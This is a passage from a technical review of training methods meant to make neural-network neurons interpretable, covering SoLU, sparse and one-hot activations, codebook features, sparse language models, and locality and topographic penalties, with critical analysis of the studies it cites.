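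The SoLU models differed from the ordinary ones in both the activation function and the LayerNorm. To separate their effects, the researchers trained a 16-layer model with the LayerNorm but without SoLU. Its share of interpretable neurons was about halfway between those of the other two 16-layer models. This suggests that the LayerNorm alone provides some of the benefit, although 60 neurons from a single model are too few to say how much.

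The three evaluators also had different standards. One found an improvement from about 20% to 60%, while the other two found an improvement from about 40% to 60%. In later discussion, the first evaluator turned out to be less willing than the others to ignore weak activations.

### Two tiers of features

Elhage and colleagues proposed that a SoLU network has two tiers of features, which would explain why weak activations matter. Features in the first tier align with neurons and dominate the layer whenever they are present. Features in the second tier are spread over many neurons and have a large effect only when no first-tier feature is present, because the LayerNorm then scales them up.

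The formula produces this behaviour. Suppose that the feature $(1,-1,1,-1)$ is spread over four neurons, and that a fifth neuron represents something else. If the fifth neuron's input is 0, the gap between the high and low neurons after the LayerNorm is 2.1, and the feature reaches the next layer at full strength. If its input is 4, the gap falls to 0.04 and the feature is almost lost, because the fifth neuron determines most of the standard deviation that the LayerNorm divides by.

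To look for second-tier features in trained models, the researchers collected examples at many levels of activation, not just the highest, and compared them before and after the LayerNorm. They had the strong impression that neurons that seemed interpretable responded to many more unrelated things after the LayerNorm, especially at low activation. One researcher checked this on a neuron that responds to "left" and "right", particularly when they describe parts of the body. He sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted this description. At low activation, unrelated examples were much more common after the LayerNorm than before.

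This was an informal study of a single neuron, and the researcher knew which examples were which. He thought the effect was too striking to come from bias. But the arithmetic alone would produce some change of this kind, because the LayerNorm divides by a different number at every token. This number is small when no neuron dominates, so weak activations at such tokens move up the ranking. The result shows that unrelated activations reach the next layer at a substantial size, but not that the next layer uses them. To show that, researchers would have to delete these activations and measure how much worse the model's predictions become.

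### The trouble with strongest activations

If second-tier features exist, the blinded study could not have found them. Evaluators looked at the values before the LayerNorm, where these features are small, and only at the passages that activated each neuron most. Elhage and colleagues later added a caveat to the paper that a neuron's strongest examples show only whether it is monosemantic when it is very active. They had hoped this would be a good sign of whether it was monosemantic in general, but further experiments made them doubt it, at least when researchers are trying to make the strong activations monosemantic. They concluded that the measure was probably a poor guide for choosing between architectures.

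Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues had already given reason for caution in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). They studied BERT, an older language model, by looking at the ten sentences with the highest value on a given coordinate of its final layer. On coordinate 221, the top sentences from a collection of Quora questions were about the meaning of songs, those from a set of Wikipedia passages began with dates, and those from a collection of novels described people taking out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Each set alone would have suggested a different, simple meaning for the coordinate. The coordinates they studied showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four collections of text.

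Bolukbasi and colleagues also tested random directions. Both of their annotators saw a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for single coordinates, 82% of those for random directions, and 14% of sets of sentences drawn at random. The coordinates belong to the residual stream, where axes are arbitrary in theory, so it makes sense that they did no better than random directions. The high rate for random directions is worrying, though, because it means that a clear pattern in a unit's top examples is weak evidence that the unit has a single meaning. This does not explain the difference between SoLU and ordinary models, since evaluators judged both in the same way. But SoLU acts most directly on the contrast between strong and weak activations, so it could improve the top examples more than the rest.

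Some researchers kept interpreting neurons from their strongest examples despite the warnings. *Neuron to Graph* (2023) used a SoLU model because of its reputation for monosemantic neurons, and worked out what each neuron did from its 20 strongest examples. Others now sample more widely. *DECODE* (2026), which evaluates automatic explanations of sparse-autoencoder features, divides each feature's examples into four bands by strength and takes five from each. Wider sampling can change the interpretation. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), one feature of an image model responded most strongly to tennis balls, but also moderately to green surfaces with painted lines, as on a tennis court. The strongest images alone would have suggested that the feature was only about the ball. Wider sampling also means more work for human judges, but *Beyond Top Activations*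 (2025) reduced the amount of labelling about thirtyfold by using importance sampling, a statistical method that picks the more informative cases more often.

The interpretations of some neurons in the SoLU models are supported by better evidence than the neurons' top examples. In a one-layer model, a neuron's only effect is to raise or lower the probabilities of particular next tokens, and researchers can read this effect directly from the weights. One neuron that responded to base64 text raised the probability of the mixed-case fragments found in such text and lowered that of ordinary English words. This check does not depend on which passages someone chose to read, though it leaves out some complications from the LayerNorm.

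In larger models, the researchers found neurons in early layers that joined fragments into words, or that distinguished the German, Dutch and Afrikaans uses of "die". A neuron in a middle layer responded to numbers only when they counted people. Some neurons in the last layers broke words back into fragments. One responded to "st" and made "rag" more likely, as in "stragglers". Before SoLU, the researchers had made almost no progress on the first feedforward layer of any model, despite considerable effort.

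For this reason, Elhage and colleagues still considered SoLU a net gain. They could understand many more features than before, even if others had become harder to study than in an ordinary model. They also warned that someone who looked only at the SoLU activations could wrongly think they had understood everything. That danger is smaller for a researcher trying to learn what kinds of features exist than for one trying to rule out a hidden search.

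### Why performance recovered

The researchers saw the recovery as the first real evidence, though circumstantial, that superposition explains polysemantic neurons. Performance fell when SoLU suppressed spread-out features and rose again when the LayerNorm let them through. But a LayerNorm has other effects, and the researchers' original reason for adding it may have been partly right.

*NormFormer* (Shleifer, Weston and Ott, 2021) had already put a LayerNorm in the same place in transformers with ordinary GeLU neurons, where there was no suppression to undo. This LayerNorm was one of several changes intended to even out the size of the training signal across layers. In a 125-million-parameter model, the changes together lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 16.37 to 15.88. With all the changes except this LayerNorm, perplexity was 16.14.

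Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so this LayerNorm reduced the loss by about 0.016. The SoLU figures imply that a model 30–50% smaller has a loss roughly 0.07 to 0.14 higher. The two experiments used different models and data, but the comparison suggests that the usual benefit of a LayerNorm is too small to explain the whole recovery. The benefit could be larger in a SoLU model, however, because SoLU's outputs are tiny whenever no neuron dominates, which could make training harder. Replacing the LayerNorm with a fixed multiplier would help test this, since it would correct the overall scale without giving an extra boost to tokens with weak activations.

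The same result also suggests that the comparison of losses slightly favors the SoLU models. The ordinary models did not have the extra LayerNorm and might have done a little better with it, so SoLU itself could still slightly reduce performance.

Another possible explanation is that SoLU without the LayerNorm also weakens features that have their own neurons. A lone input of 4 comes out as 3.8, but if a second neuron also receives 4, both come out as about 2. The two features interfere with each other even though neither is in superposition. When $k$ neurons have equally large inputs, the softmax reduces each output to about $1/k$ of what it would be alone. With a LayerNorm in a wide layer, each output falls only to about $1/\sqrt{k}$. If ten such features were present, each would keep about a tenth of its strength without the LayerNorm and about a third with it. Some of the lost performance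 may have come from this competition, and the LayerNorm would have reduced it whether or not the network used superposition.

### Later tests of activation functions

*The Effect of Activation Functions On Superposition in Toy Models* compared SoLU with five other functions in the compress-and-reconstruct toy model described earlier. With SoLU, a model with ten features and five dimensions had every feature in superposition, however common the features were. GeLU produced less superposition than ReLU, and tanh, an S-shaped function with outputs between −1 and 1, produced almost none.

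In a larger version with 200 features and 20 dimensions, SoLU scored nearly 20 features per dimension on the study's measure when features were rare. This cannot be a literal count, since 200 features in 20 dimensions is only ten per dimension. The measure probably depends on the length of the feature vectors, and if so, SoLU made them longer.

These results do not contradict those from language models, because the toy model applies the activation function to its output and not to a hidden layer of neurons. SoLU therefore has to reproduce several independent numbers at once, and it is poorly suited to this because it favours the largest. The superposition is in the compressed vector, which has no activation function. The toy model also had no LayerNorm.

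*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger, 2022) used a more relevant design, in which a network with a hidden layer of 1,024 neurons had to recover 512 features that had been compressed into 64 dimensions. To measure how monosemantic a neuron was, Jermyn and colleagues activated each feature in turn and divided the neuron's largest response by the sum of all its responses. They counted a neuron as monosemantic if the result was above 0.999. This measure takes weak responses into account, which a reading of top examples does not.

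Networks trained at different speeds reached the same loss with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. In the most monosemantic of these, 503 of the 512 features each had exactly one dedicated neuron. The researchers could also produce highly monosemantic networks at any training speed by starting the neurons' offsets at about −1, so that each neuron stayed inactive unless its input was fairly large. This worked with both ReLU and GeLU, though GeLU was more sensitive to the starting value. These networks had twice as many neurons as features. Among networks with between 256 and 512 neurons, the more monosemantic ones had a slightly higher loss.

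Jermyn and colleagues also tried SoLU, but it behaved so differently that they stopped without a clear result. Even their most monosemantic ReLU networks kept a small group of neurons that responded to most of the features. There were 65 of these neurons when the input had 64 dimensions, and 33 when it had 32. The researchers found that together these neurons performed an approximately linear calculation that adjusted the confidence of the network's output.

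## Sparse activations and why single neurons stay ambiguous

SoLU shrank weak activations, but the LayerNorm after it could enlarge them again, and features may have reached later layers that way. A stricter constraint sets most activations to exactly zero, so later rescaling cannot recover the information they carried. Researchers have tried to do this with both penalties and hard limits.

The usual penalty is the L1 penalty, which adds up the sizes of the activations:

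$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_i |h_i|$$

Here $h_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A feature of length 1 along a single neuron's axis adds 1 to the sum. If the same feature is spread evenly over four neurons, each has an activation of 0.5 and the sum is 2. For $n$ neurons, the sum is $\sqrt{n}$. The penalty therefore favours features that line up with neurons.

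However, the network can lower the penalty without changing what the layer computes. Halving a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias, and doubling its outgoing weights, halves its share of the penalty and leaves the layer's output the same. Weight decay limits this rescaling.

A hard limit, called top-k, keeps the $k$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero. With $k=2$, for example, $(4, 1, 3, 0.5)$ becomes $(4, 0, 3, 0)$. The extreme case is $k=1$, or one-hot activations, where only one neuron is active at a time.

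People reasonably expected one-hot activations to end superposition. In a toy model, Elhage and colleagues found two neurons that represented three features: one by the first neuron alone, one by the second alone, and one by both together. One-hot activations rule out the third pattern, so two features must use either separate neurons or exactly the same neuron, and their directions can't partly overlap.

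Elhage and colleagues wanted a complete list of a model's features because it would help someone argue that the model has no circuit for, say, deliberate deception. If every neuron stood for one feature, listing the neurons would provide this.

### Why training favours ambiguous neurons

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe several attempts to train language models with sparse activations, including one-hot activations. Superposition disappeared, as expected, but individual neurons still responded to unrelated things, which they attribute to the loss function. They concluded that the approach was "fundamentally non-viable" and turned to sparse autoencoders.

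Suppose two equally common contexts, A and B, call for different next tokens, and one neuron is available to handle both. Both contexts are a tiny part of the data. When the neuron is inactive, the network's default prediction gives each of 1,000 tokens a probability of 1/1000.

If the neuron fires only in context A, the network can predict A's token with certainty, but B's token keeps its default probability of 1/1000. Cross-entropy, the loss used to train language models, is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct token. The average loss over the two contexts is therefore $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 1000 \approx 3.45$ nats, the unit for natural logarithms. A neuron that fires in both contexts is ambiguous, but it lets the network give each token a probability of one half, which reduces the average loss to $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats.

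Squared error gives a different result. For each prediction, it adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the correct ones. The table shows both losses when A and B are equally common and when B makes up 1% of cases.

| | Cross-entropy | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Equally common, neuron fires on A only | 3.45 | 0.50 |
| Equally common, neuron fires on both | 0.69 | 0.50 |
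| B is 1% of cases, neuron fires on A only | 0.069 | 0.010 |
| B is 1% of cases, neuron fires on both | 0.056 | 0.020 |

Under squared error, the ambiguous and dedicated neurons give the same loss when the contexts are equally common, and the dedicated neuron gives a lower loss when they are not. Under cross-entropy, the ambiguous neuron gives a lower loss even when B is 99 times rarer than A. The difference comes from the logarithm, which heavily penalizes giving the correct token a tiny probability. With equally common contexts, sharing the neuron raises the loss by 0.69 nats in context A and lowers it by 6.2 nats in context B.

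Bricken and colleagues give an example with four equally common contexts, each with its own next token. A neuron that fires in one context leaves a loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$, while one that fires in two leaves $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, because an on-or-off neuron conveys the most information when it is on half the time. With 100 such contexts, a neuron that fires in only one lowers the loss from 4.61 to 4.55, and a neuron that fires in 50 lowers it to 3.91. Squared error is again the same however the neuron divides the contexts.

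This helps explain why results from toy models were more encouraging. Jermyn and colleagues trained their networks on squared error, and the monosemantic ones had no higher loss than the others. On a second task, computing absolute values, the more monosemantic networks had lower loss.

The argument applies only while neurons are scarce. With a second neuron, A and B could have one each and the loss would fall to zero. Language has a very long tail of rare contexts, so some neurons will plausibly always be shared, but a model could still be mostly monosemantic. Bricken and colleagues give no measurements from their one-hot models alongside the argument, so it is hard to tell how ambiguous the neurons were.

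Even if several neurons can be active at once, each one can still be ambiguous. If one neuron fires for A and B, and another for A and C, the two together identify A, although neither does so alone. In a transformer, the residual stream also carries information around the feedforward layer, so later layers may still distinguish A from B even when a neuron fires for both.

Sparsity may also cause some mixing. According to *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), sparse regularization was one cause of the polysemantic neurons that Lecomte and colleagues found. For example, the penalty might push each feature onto a single neuron, and two features might happen to land on the same one.

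### Codebook features

In the same month, *Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) proposed a constraint that removes activation strength altogether. A codebook is a learned list of vectors, called codes, typically 10,000 long. The method compares a layer's output with every code, picks the $k$ most similar in direction, and passes on their plain sum. Each code is either present or absent, so a feature cannot persist as a weak activation of a code. Choosing 8 codes out of 10,000 conveys at most 91 bits, whereas a vector of 1,024 16-bit numbers can hold 16,384.

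Tamkin and colleagues added codebooks to existing models and fine-tuned them. One test used number sequences from an artificial machine with 100 states, too many to recover easily by reading the 128 neurons in each layer one at a time. With one code active at a time, codes identified states with 97.1% precision, against 70.5% for the best matching neurons. But the share of valid moves in the model's generated sequences fell from 97% to 64%. The model needed 128 codes active at a time to get back to 96%.

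In later layers, more codes responded to several states. States that shared a code tended to have similar next tokens, which fits the cross-entropy argument, since merging such states raises the loss only slightly. A shortage of codes can't explain the sharing here, because the last feedforward layer used only 247 of its 10,000 codes. Tamkin and colleagues suspect that the later layers had shifted from identifying the state to predicting what follows. If so, a code shared by several states may still represent a sensible feature.

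For natural language, they fine-tuned a 410-million-parameter model on Wikipedia articles. With eight codes per attention head, the loss rose from 2.41 to 2.74, which is about the loss of an ordinary 160-million-parameter model. The codes gave fairly direct control over the topic of the generated text. Switching on the codes for football raised the share of texts that mentioned football from 7.5% to 95%.

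This model had codebooks only on its attention heads, so they did not constrain how its feedforward layers represented features. Tamkin and colleagues also left codebooks off the residual stream because an intact stream makes deep networks easier to train. In a smaller model, a code for fighting fired on the word "the" but not on the neighbouring word "quarrel". They suspected that the network stored information at nearby tokens and retrieved it through attention, so someone examining one token at a time would easily miss that information.

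*Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) later tested on-or-off units in dictionaries trained to explain a finished model. The units were generally more interpretable, but some fired extremely often and had no clear meaning, which cancelled out the gain.

### Language models trained with sparse activations

Newer projects impose sparsity during pretraining instead of adding it to a finished model. In *TopK Language Models*, Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025) kept only 64 of the 1,024 or 2,048 coordinates in each layer's output vector, except in the last two layers. They phased this limit in over the first fifth of training.

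Judging by the paper's own figures, the loss of performance seems larger than the modest one it reports. In the largest model, with 24 layers, perplexity rose from 9.33 to 11.63, which is worse than the 11.22 of an ordinary model with eight layers. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, fell from 64% to 33%, not far above guessing. Some other scores barely changed, but on several of those tests the ordinary model was already close to guessing.

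The coordinates became more selective. Takahashi and colleagues measured how widely each coordinate's activity was spread over the 32,000-token vocabulary. In the constrained layers, the average was equivalent to an even spread over roughly 400 to 1,100 tokens, compared with about 12,000 in the early layers of the ordinary model. This comparison exaggerates the sparse model's advantage, because the axes of an ordinary residual stream are arbitrary and a coordinate that is usually zero will tend to score as selective regardless of what it represents.

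Selectivity dropped sharply in the two unconstrained layers, but leaving them unconstrained improved performance. In an eight-layer model, perplexity was 19.40 with every layer constrained and 16.13 with the last two unconstrained, compared with 14.67 for the ordinary model. This resembles the result with SoLU, where performance recovered once the network had a less constrained route. The study measures how selective the unconstrained layers are, but not what they represent.

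Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) preserved performance much better in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*. They combined ReLU with a mild L1 penalty in the feedforward layers of models with up to 2 billion parameters. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the penalty reduced the average number of active neurons per layer from 911 of 5,632 to fewer than 30, and mean accuracy on seven tasks went from 46.4% to 46.2%. Their aim was speed, and they did not test whether the neurons had become easier to interpret.

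An L1 penalty limits the average number of neurons active per token, but individual tokens can far exceed that average. In many layers, the token that activated the most neurons activated over ten times as many as the average token. Even under the strongest penalty, which left less than one neuron active on average, a few tokens activated several hundred. Cetin and colleagues call this "a reallocation of capacity". Words such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde" activated the most neurons, while fragments of web links activated some of the fewest. The average therefore understates how much there is to explain at the tokens that carry the most information.

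The effect of an L1 penalty also depends on the rest of the design. In *Model Casting and Low-Parameter Gating* (2026), an L1 penalty alone produced little sparsity and hurt performance more than the proposed method did, probably because the models started with SiLU, a smooth function that rarely outputs exactly zero. Some models become sparse without an L1 penalty. *BitSparse* (2026) found that about 93% of feedforward activations were zero in an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron-H model, which uses squared ReLU.

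The best evidence that sparsity can make neurons more readable comes from a much smaller model. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) trained five-layer models on simple children's stories. The main model had 8,192 neurons in each feedforward layer, only eight of which could be active at a time. To score a neuron, a language model described it from the passages that activated it most strongly, then used the description to judge which of 20 new passages would activate it. Accuracy averaged 87%, compared with 50% for guessing. A dense model with the same loss scored 61%, and a dense model with equally wide layers scored 67%, so most of the gain came from sparsity rather than width.

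These scores may be somewhat too high. The test sampled active passages in proportion to activation strength, so weak activations had little influence, and telling active passages from inactive ones can be easy. In the study of binary dictionaries, a feature for "searching" scored perfectly on similar tests but failed to fire on many uses of the word. However, Korznikov and colleagues also inspected 20 random neurons at several levels of activation and found a specific concept for each.

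The sparse model needed feedforward layers eight times as wide as the dense model's to reach the same loss. To see what happens without this extra width, the researchers trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers. Each dense neuron drew most of its activity from about 150 sparse neurons, which often had unrelated meanings. One dense neuron mixed body parts, time expressions and two kinds of verb or adverb pattern.

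This result suggests that extra width can remove much of the pressure toward ambiguous neurons, even with cross-entropy training. But children's stories have a small vocabulary and few rare facts, so 8,192 neurons per layer may be enough to represent most of the features the model needs. A general language model needs far more rare features and could require much wider layers.

The improvement also applies only to the feedforward neurons. In one example, about a hungry character looking for something to "eat", 11 neurons reproduced 95% of the probability the model gave to that word. The other neurons were switched off but every attention head was left running, so these 11 neurons do not fully explain the prediction. Removing them still left a fifth of the original probability. Korznikov, Takahashi, Cetin and their colleagues do not report searching for features that had moved into the unconstrained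 parts of their models.

Ordinary neurons may also be a better baseline than is often assumed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that feedforward neurons in ordinary language models gave circuits as sparse as those built from sparse-autoencoder features. About a hundred neurons were enough to control whether a verb agreed with its subject. To measure how much the sparsity constraint reduces circuit size, researchers would need to compare a sparse model's circuits with those extracted by the same method from a dense model of equal loss.

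## Locality penalties and what a simple wiring diagram shows

The constraints so far limit how many neurons are active at once. Locality penalties instead act on the connections between neurons. They give each neuron a position in space and penalize long connections more than short ones, so neurons that work together tend to end up close together.

Ordinary training does not tend to place related neurons near each other, because reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their weights, changes neither the loss nor the usual penalties. In a brain, by contrast, long connections use energy, take up room and delay signals, and neighbouring cells often do related work.

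### Brain-inspired modular training

Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing Is Believing*, turned this idea into a training method with three parts. The first part gives each neuron a position in a plane. Each layer is a horizontal row of width $A$ with evenly spaced neurons, and neighbouring rows are $y_*$ apart. The length $d$ of a connection is the horizontal distance between its two neurons plus $y_*$.

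The second part is a penalty on length times absolute weight, added up over all connections:

$$\ell = \ell_{\text{pred}} + \lambda \sum d\,|w|$$

A similar term penalizes the biases. If $A = 0$, all connections have the same length and the weight term is an ordinary L1 penalty. In several experiments, $A$ was 2 and $y_*$ was 0.1. A connection across the full width then had a length of 2.1, so its penalty was 21 times that of a vertical connection with the same weight.

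The third part is swapping. Gradient descent can get stuck with a neuron on the wrong side of its layer, because moving it would mean weakening its connections in one place and rebuilding them in another. So every 200 steps, the algorithm takes the neurons with the largest total weights and swaps each with the neuron in the same layer that gives the largest drop in the penalty.

A swap leaves the function that the network computes unchanged. If $P$ is a matrix that reorders the neurons, then

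$$W_2 P^\top \sigma(P W_1 x + P b_1) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x + b_1).$$

Unlike a rotation, reordering the neurons does not interfere with the nonlinearity. Every neuron responds to the same inputs after a swap as before, so a polysemantic neuron remains polysemantic. The swap makes the wiring diagram clearer without changing the computation. It can still affect later training, because the moved neuron's connections are now shorter and the penalty shrinks them less.

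Liu and colleagues compared versions of the method on a small task with two outputs, $x_1x_4 + x_2x_3$ and $x_1x_4 - x_2x_3$. The full method gave the tidiest diagram, with two clear parallel modules. They also deleted the smallest weights step by step and tracked how the loss rose. The distance penalty beat plain L1 on this test and did about as well without swaps as with them, so swapping seems to have mainly improved the diagram on this task.

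### What the diagrams leave out

The diagrams show every weight as a line whose thickness is proportional to the weight's size relative to the largest in its layer. Liu and colleagues note that the diagrams look sparse because the naked eye cannot see the thinnest lines.

Many connections too thin to see in the diagram can have a large combined effect. Suppose a neuron has one incoming weight of 1 and 99 of 0.02. If all its inputs are equally active, the 99 thin connections contribute 1.98, almost twice as much as the visible one. The L1 part of the penalty discourages this arrangement, so it may be rare in these networks, but the diagram alone can't rule it out. Researchers can check by deleting the thin connections and measuring the loss.

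Even an accurate diagram shows only which parts of a network depend on which. In one experiment, the outputs were $x_2^2 + \sin(\pi x_4)$ and $(x_1 + x_3)^3$, and the network correctly split into two modules that shared no inputs. To find out what the modules computed, Liu and colleagues had to work through the algebra. They found, for example, that a single neuron and a linear term can approximate a square between −1 and 1:

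$$x^2 \approx -1.33x + 1.84\,\mathrm{SiLU}(1.53x)$$

This was possible because so few weights mattered, which is a real benefit of the method.

A harder case was modular addition, in which the network receives two whole numbers below 59 and outputs the remainder when their sum is divided by 59. The diagram had three separate branches. Two placed the numbers on a circle, and the third placed them on a bow-tie shape in three dimensions. (A later section covers curved representations.) The branches worked together rather than as three independent solutions, since removing one reduced accuracy from 100% to 15%, 29% or 34%, depending on the branch. Random guessing would score about 2%.

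Each of the three branches seems more likely to supply part of the answer than to act like a voter in a majority vote, the comparison Liu and colleagues make. If each branch could usually find the answer alone, losing one would do little harm. Suppose a branch scores every candidate by the cosine of its angle from the correct answer on the circle. The correct answer scores 1, but its two nearest neighbours score 0.994, so the network needs the other branches to separate them. An explanation of the network therefore has to cover how the branches combine. When the researchers added tiny random noise to the starting weights, the branches stayed in mostly the same positions, but the connections from the second layer to the output changed considerably.

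In another task, the network had to combine two reorderings of four objects into one. Only nine neurons in its input representation remained active. Mathematicians can represent these reorderings as 3×3 matrices, which have nine entries, so the network seemed to be using those matrices. Liu and colleagues then tested whether the nine neurons' activations were a linear transformation of the matrix entries. The best fit left an error equal to 56% of the representation's total squared size. They conjecture that the network combines several representations.

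They also trained a two-layer transformer to infer a multiplier $w$ from an example, $x_1$ and $y_1 = wx_1$, and predict $wx$ for a new $x$. Earlier research on transformers had found $w$ encoded linearly, meaning that a weighted sum of activations recovers it. In the penalized transformer, several neurons correlated with $w$ but none determined it, and pairs of neurons encoded it nonlinearly. The diagram helped locate these neurons but didn't show how to read $w$ from them. The network may not even have computed $w$ by that point, because any two neurons that hold $x_1$ and $y_1$ determine $w$ as the ratio $y_1/x_1$.

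Liu and colleagues removed LayerNorm from this transformer because it conflicts with sparsity. Swapping is more restricted in transformers. All layers share the residual stream, so its coordinates must keep the same order in every layer. Individual attention neurons can only be swapped within a head.

### Costs, and a test with automated circuit discovery

The table gives the cost in performance for each task.

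| Task | Ordinary training | Full method |
|---|---|---|
| Formula with independent parts (loss) | 0.0058 | 0.0074 |
| Formula with shared features (loss) | 0.000011 | 0.000085 |
| Formula with nested steps (loss) | 0.00012 | 0.0013 |
| Two-moon classification (accuracy) | 100% | 100% |
| Modular addition (accuracy) | 100% | 100% |
| Reordering four objects (accuracy) | 100% | 100% |
| Inferring a multiplier (loss) | 0.000072 | 0.00018 |
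| Handwritten digits (accuracy) | 98.5% | 98.0% |

Liu and colleagues describe the drop in performance as absent or modest. The losses are small in absolute terms, but one rose about eightfold and another about elevenfold. Tasks that both networks solve perfectly are little help in measuring the drop, because a small decrease in precision may not change accuracy.

*Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, 2024) tested whether such networks make it easier to extract circuits automatically, using small classifiers of handwritten digits. To find the neurons that detect circles, Nainani copied activations from a network's run on an 8 into its run on a 3, one neuron at a time, and kept the neurons that brought the output closest to the output for the 8. Nainani used a similar comparison, for example between a 4 and a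 9, to look for neurons that detect straight lines.

For circles, the extracted circuit's output differed from the full network's by 1.27 with the full method, 2.34 with L1 alone and 8.94 with ordinary training. For lines, the differences were 1.33, 1.38 and 7.12, so nearly all the gain came from L1 rather than locality. Nainani did not adjust these numbers for the scale of the outputs, and if the penalties shrank the outputs, that would explain part of the gap from ordinary training. The full method produced sparser circuits than L1 alone, but this shortened a roughly 90-second search by only about two seconds, and swapping increased the memory needed for training by about half. Nainani also warns that squeezing a network into fewer neurons might make all of them polysemantic.

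Training can shrink circuits without any locality penalty. In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) fine-tuned language models to concentrate a chosen behaviour. The resulting circuits had, on average, about an eighth as many connections as the circuits that the strongest existing method found in the original models. Each feedforward layer counts as one component, however many neurons it contains, so a small diagram can still leave out a lot of computation.

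### Topographic networks

Another kind of locality penalty makes neighbouring neurons similar instead of making connections short. Researchers call the resulting networks topographic, after the maps in the brain's visual areas. *TopoNets* (Deb, Deb and Murty, 2025) arranges a layer's units on a two-dimensional grid, blurs the grid of weights, and rewards the network when the original resembles the blurred copy. This does not reward monosemantic units, because two neighbours with identical weights satisfy it perfectly even if both respond to the same five unrelated features.

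The penalty makes networks easier to compress. When Deb and colleagues deleted the smallest weights from image and language models, topographic models lost less performance than ordinary ones. One language model still performed well after they shrank the grids in its topographic layers by 80%, which cut the whole model from 125.6 to 102.3 million parameters. The penalty can also lower performance, depending on its strength. In one image classifier, the strongest setting reduced accuracy by 25%.

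The models' activations also varied along fewer independent directions. The models may have represented fewer features, or they may have packed the same features into fewer dimensions, with more superposition. Effective dimensionality, the measure Deb and colleagues used, cannot distinguish the two.

In *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026) examined interpretability directly. They trained nine vision transformers on photographs from 100 classes, with three random seeds at each of three penalty strengths. The penalty was the sum of squared differences between the weights of neighbouring units among the 384 outputs of each attention layer.

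For each of 20 classes, they picked the 16 units that the class activated most. They copied these units' activations from an image of the class into a run on another image, and compared the change in the network's output with the change from copying 16 random units. Without the penalty, the chosen units had 1.68 times the effect of random ones. This ratio rose to 2.27 with a weak penalty and 2.79 with a strong one. The increase from 1.68 to 2.79 is large, at 0.95 standard deviations.

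The evidence is weaker than the reported p-value of less than 0.0001 suggests. Its calculation treats 60 combinations of class and seed as independent, although they come from only three networks at each penalty strength. Comparing the networks' averages gives p = 0.082. The 16 units were also at most loosely clustered, since Ranka and colleagues chose them by activation, not position, and the strong penalty brought them only 6.1% closer together. The most active units became more influential, but the experiment does not show that their closeness was the reason. In a smaller transformer, the ratio never rose above 1.42.

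Average monosemanticity barely changed, from 0.234 to 0.236 on a scale where 1 means a unit responds to a single class. These units feed directly into the residual stream, so there was little reason to expect individual units to have clear meanings. The measure could also miss a unit that responds cleanly to something other than a class, such as stripes. Accuracy fell from 61.2% to 59.6%. A sparse autoencoder used 11% fewer active entries on the strongly penalized networks, but differences in accuracy could explain much of this drop, and more than 1,100 entries were still active at a time.

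Blurring the activations of an unorganized layer can be enough to make it look organized. *TopoLM* (Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues, 2024) trained a 12-block topographic language model, in which nearby units should have correlated activations. The model developed clusters of units that preferred nouns or verbs. It scored 0.48 on a measure of clustering whose maximum is 1, compared with 0.11 for an ordinary model. But blurring the activations to imitate a brain scanner raised the ordinary model's score to 0.60.

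When the units kept the same positions in every layer, the model satisfied the penalty by copying one spatial pattern through the whole network, so Rathi and colleagues gave each layer its own random arrangement. The final model's loss was 3.075, compared with 2.966 for the ordinary one. By the rough conversion from the SoLU experiments, this gap is like making the model 30–50% smaller, though those experiments used different models and data. The final model's score on a grammar test fell from 76% to 71%, while its score on a set of language-understanding tasks rose from 65% to 68%.

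Binhuraib, Tuckute and Blauch (2025), in *Topoformer*, built locality into the attention layers of a BERT model. This required a single attention head per layer, which lowered the average score on the same kind of language tasks from 78.1 to 76.9. The spatial constraints lowered it further to 75.3. The maps were smooth and easy to visualize, but activations for different categories of sentence overlapped heavily, as in ordinary models, and Binhuraib and colleagues acknowledge that polysemanticity remains a problem.

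### Modules with separate jobs

Locality seems most useful when a task divides into parts. In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) used reinforcement learning, with a distance-weighted penalty and swaps, to train small networks to move through grid worlds. The networks formed separate modules for separate axes of movement, such as left–right and up–down. An algorithm could find these modules from the weights and correlations between neurons.

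To check what a module did, the researchers set all its parameters to −50, which effectively disabled it. Disabling one module in one network reduced forward and backward moves by 83%, and disabling a different module in another network reduced up and down moves by 95%. In a network with a weaker penalty, the separation was less clean, and disabling the left–right module reduced left and right moves by only 42%. These interventions are much better evidence than a tidy diagram, because the branches in the modular addition network also looked separate, but removing any one of them damaged the whole calculation.

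The networks had 89–96.5% fewer parameters than ordinary ones, but their success rates fell by 11.4% and 12.5% in two environments with moving obstacles, and by 0.8% in a third without them. Under strong penalties, the modules in the obstacle environments became fully independent, and the networks relied increasingly on the goal's position rather than the obstacles' positions. The networks were therefore simpler partly because they handled less of the task.

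Soligo and colleagues also used the method on a network that played the video game Pong. The task did not divide into parts, and the network formed only one module. But the sparse diagram showed strong connections from the opponent's position. The opponent always followed the ball, so its position was a useful clue to where the ball was. The network would have played badly against an opponent with a different strategy. When the researchers removed the opponent's position from the input and retrained the network, its performance fell only slightly.

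## Transformers trained with mostly zero weights

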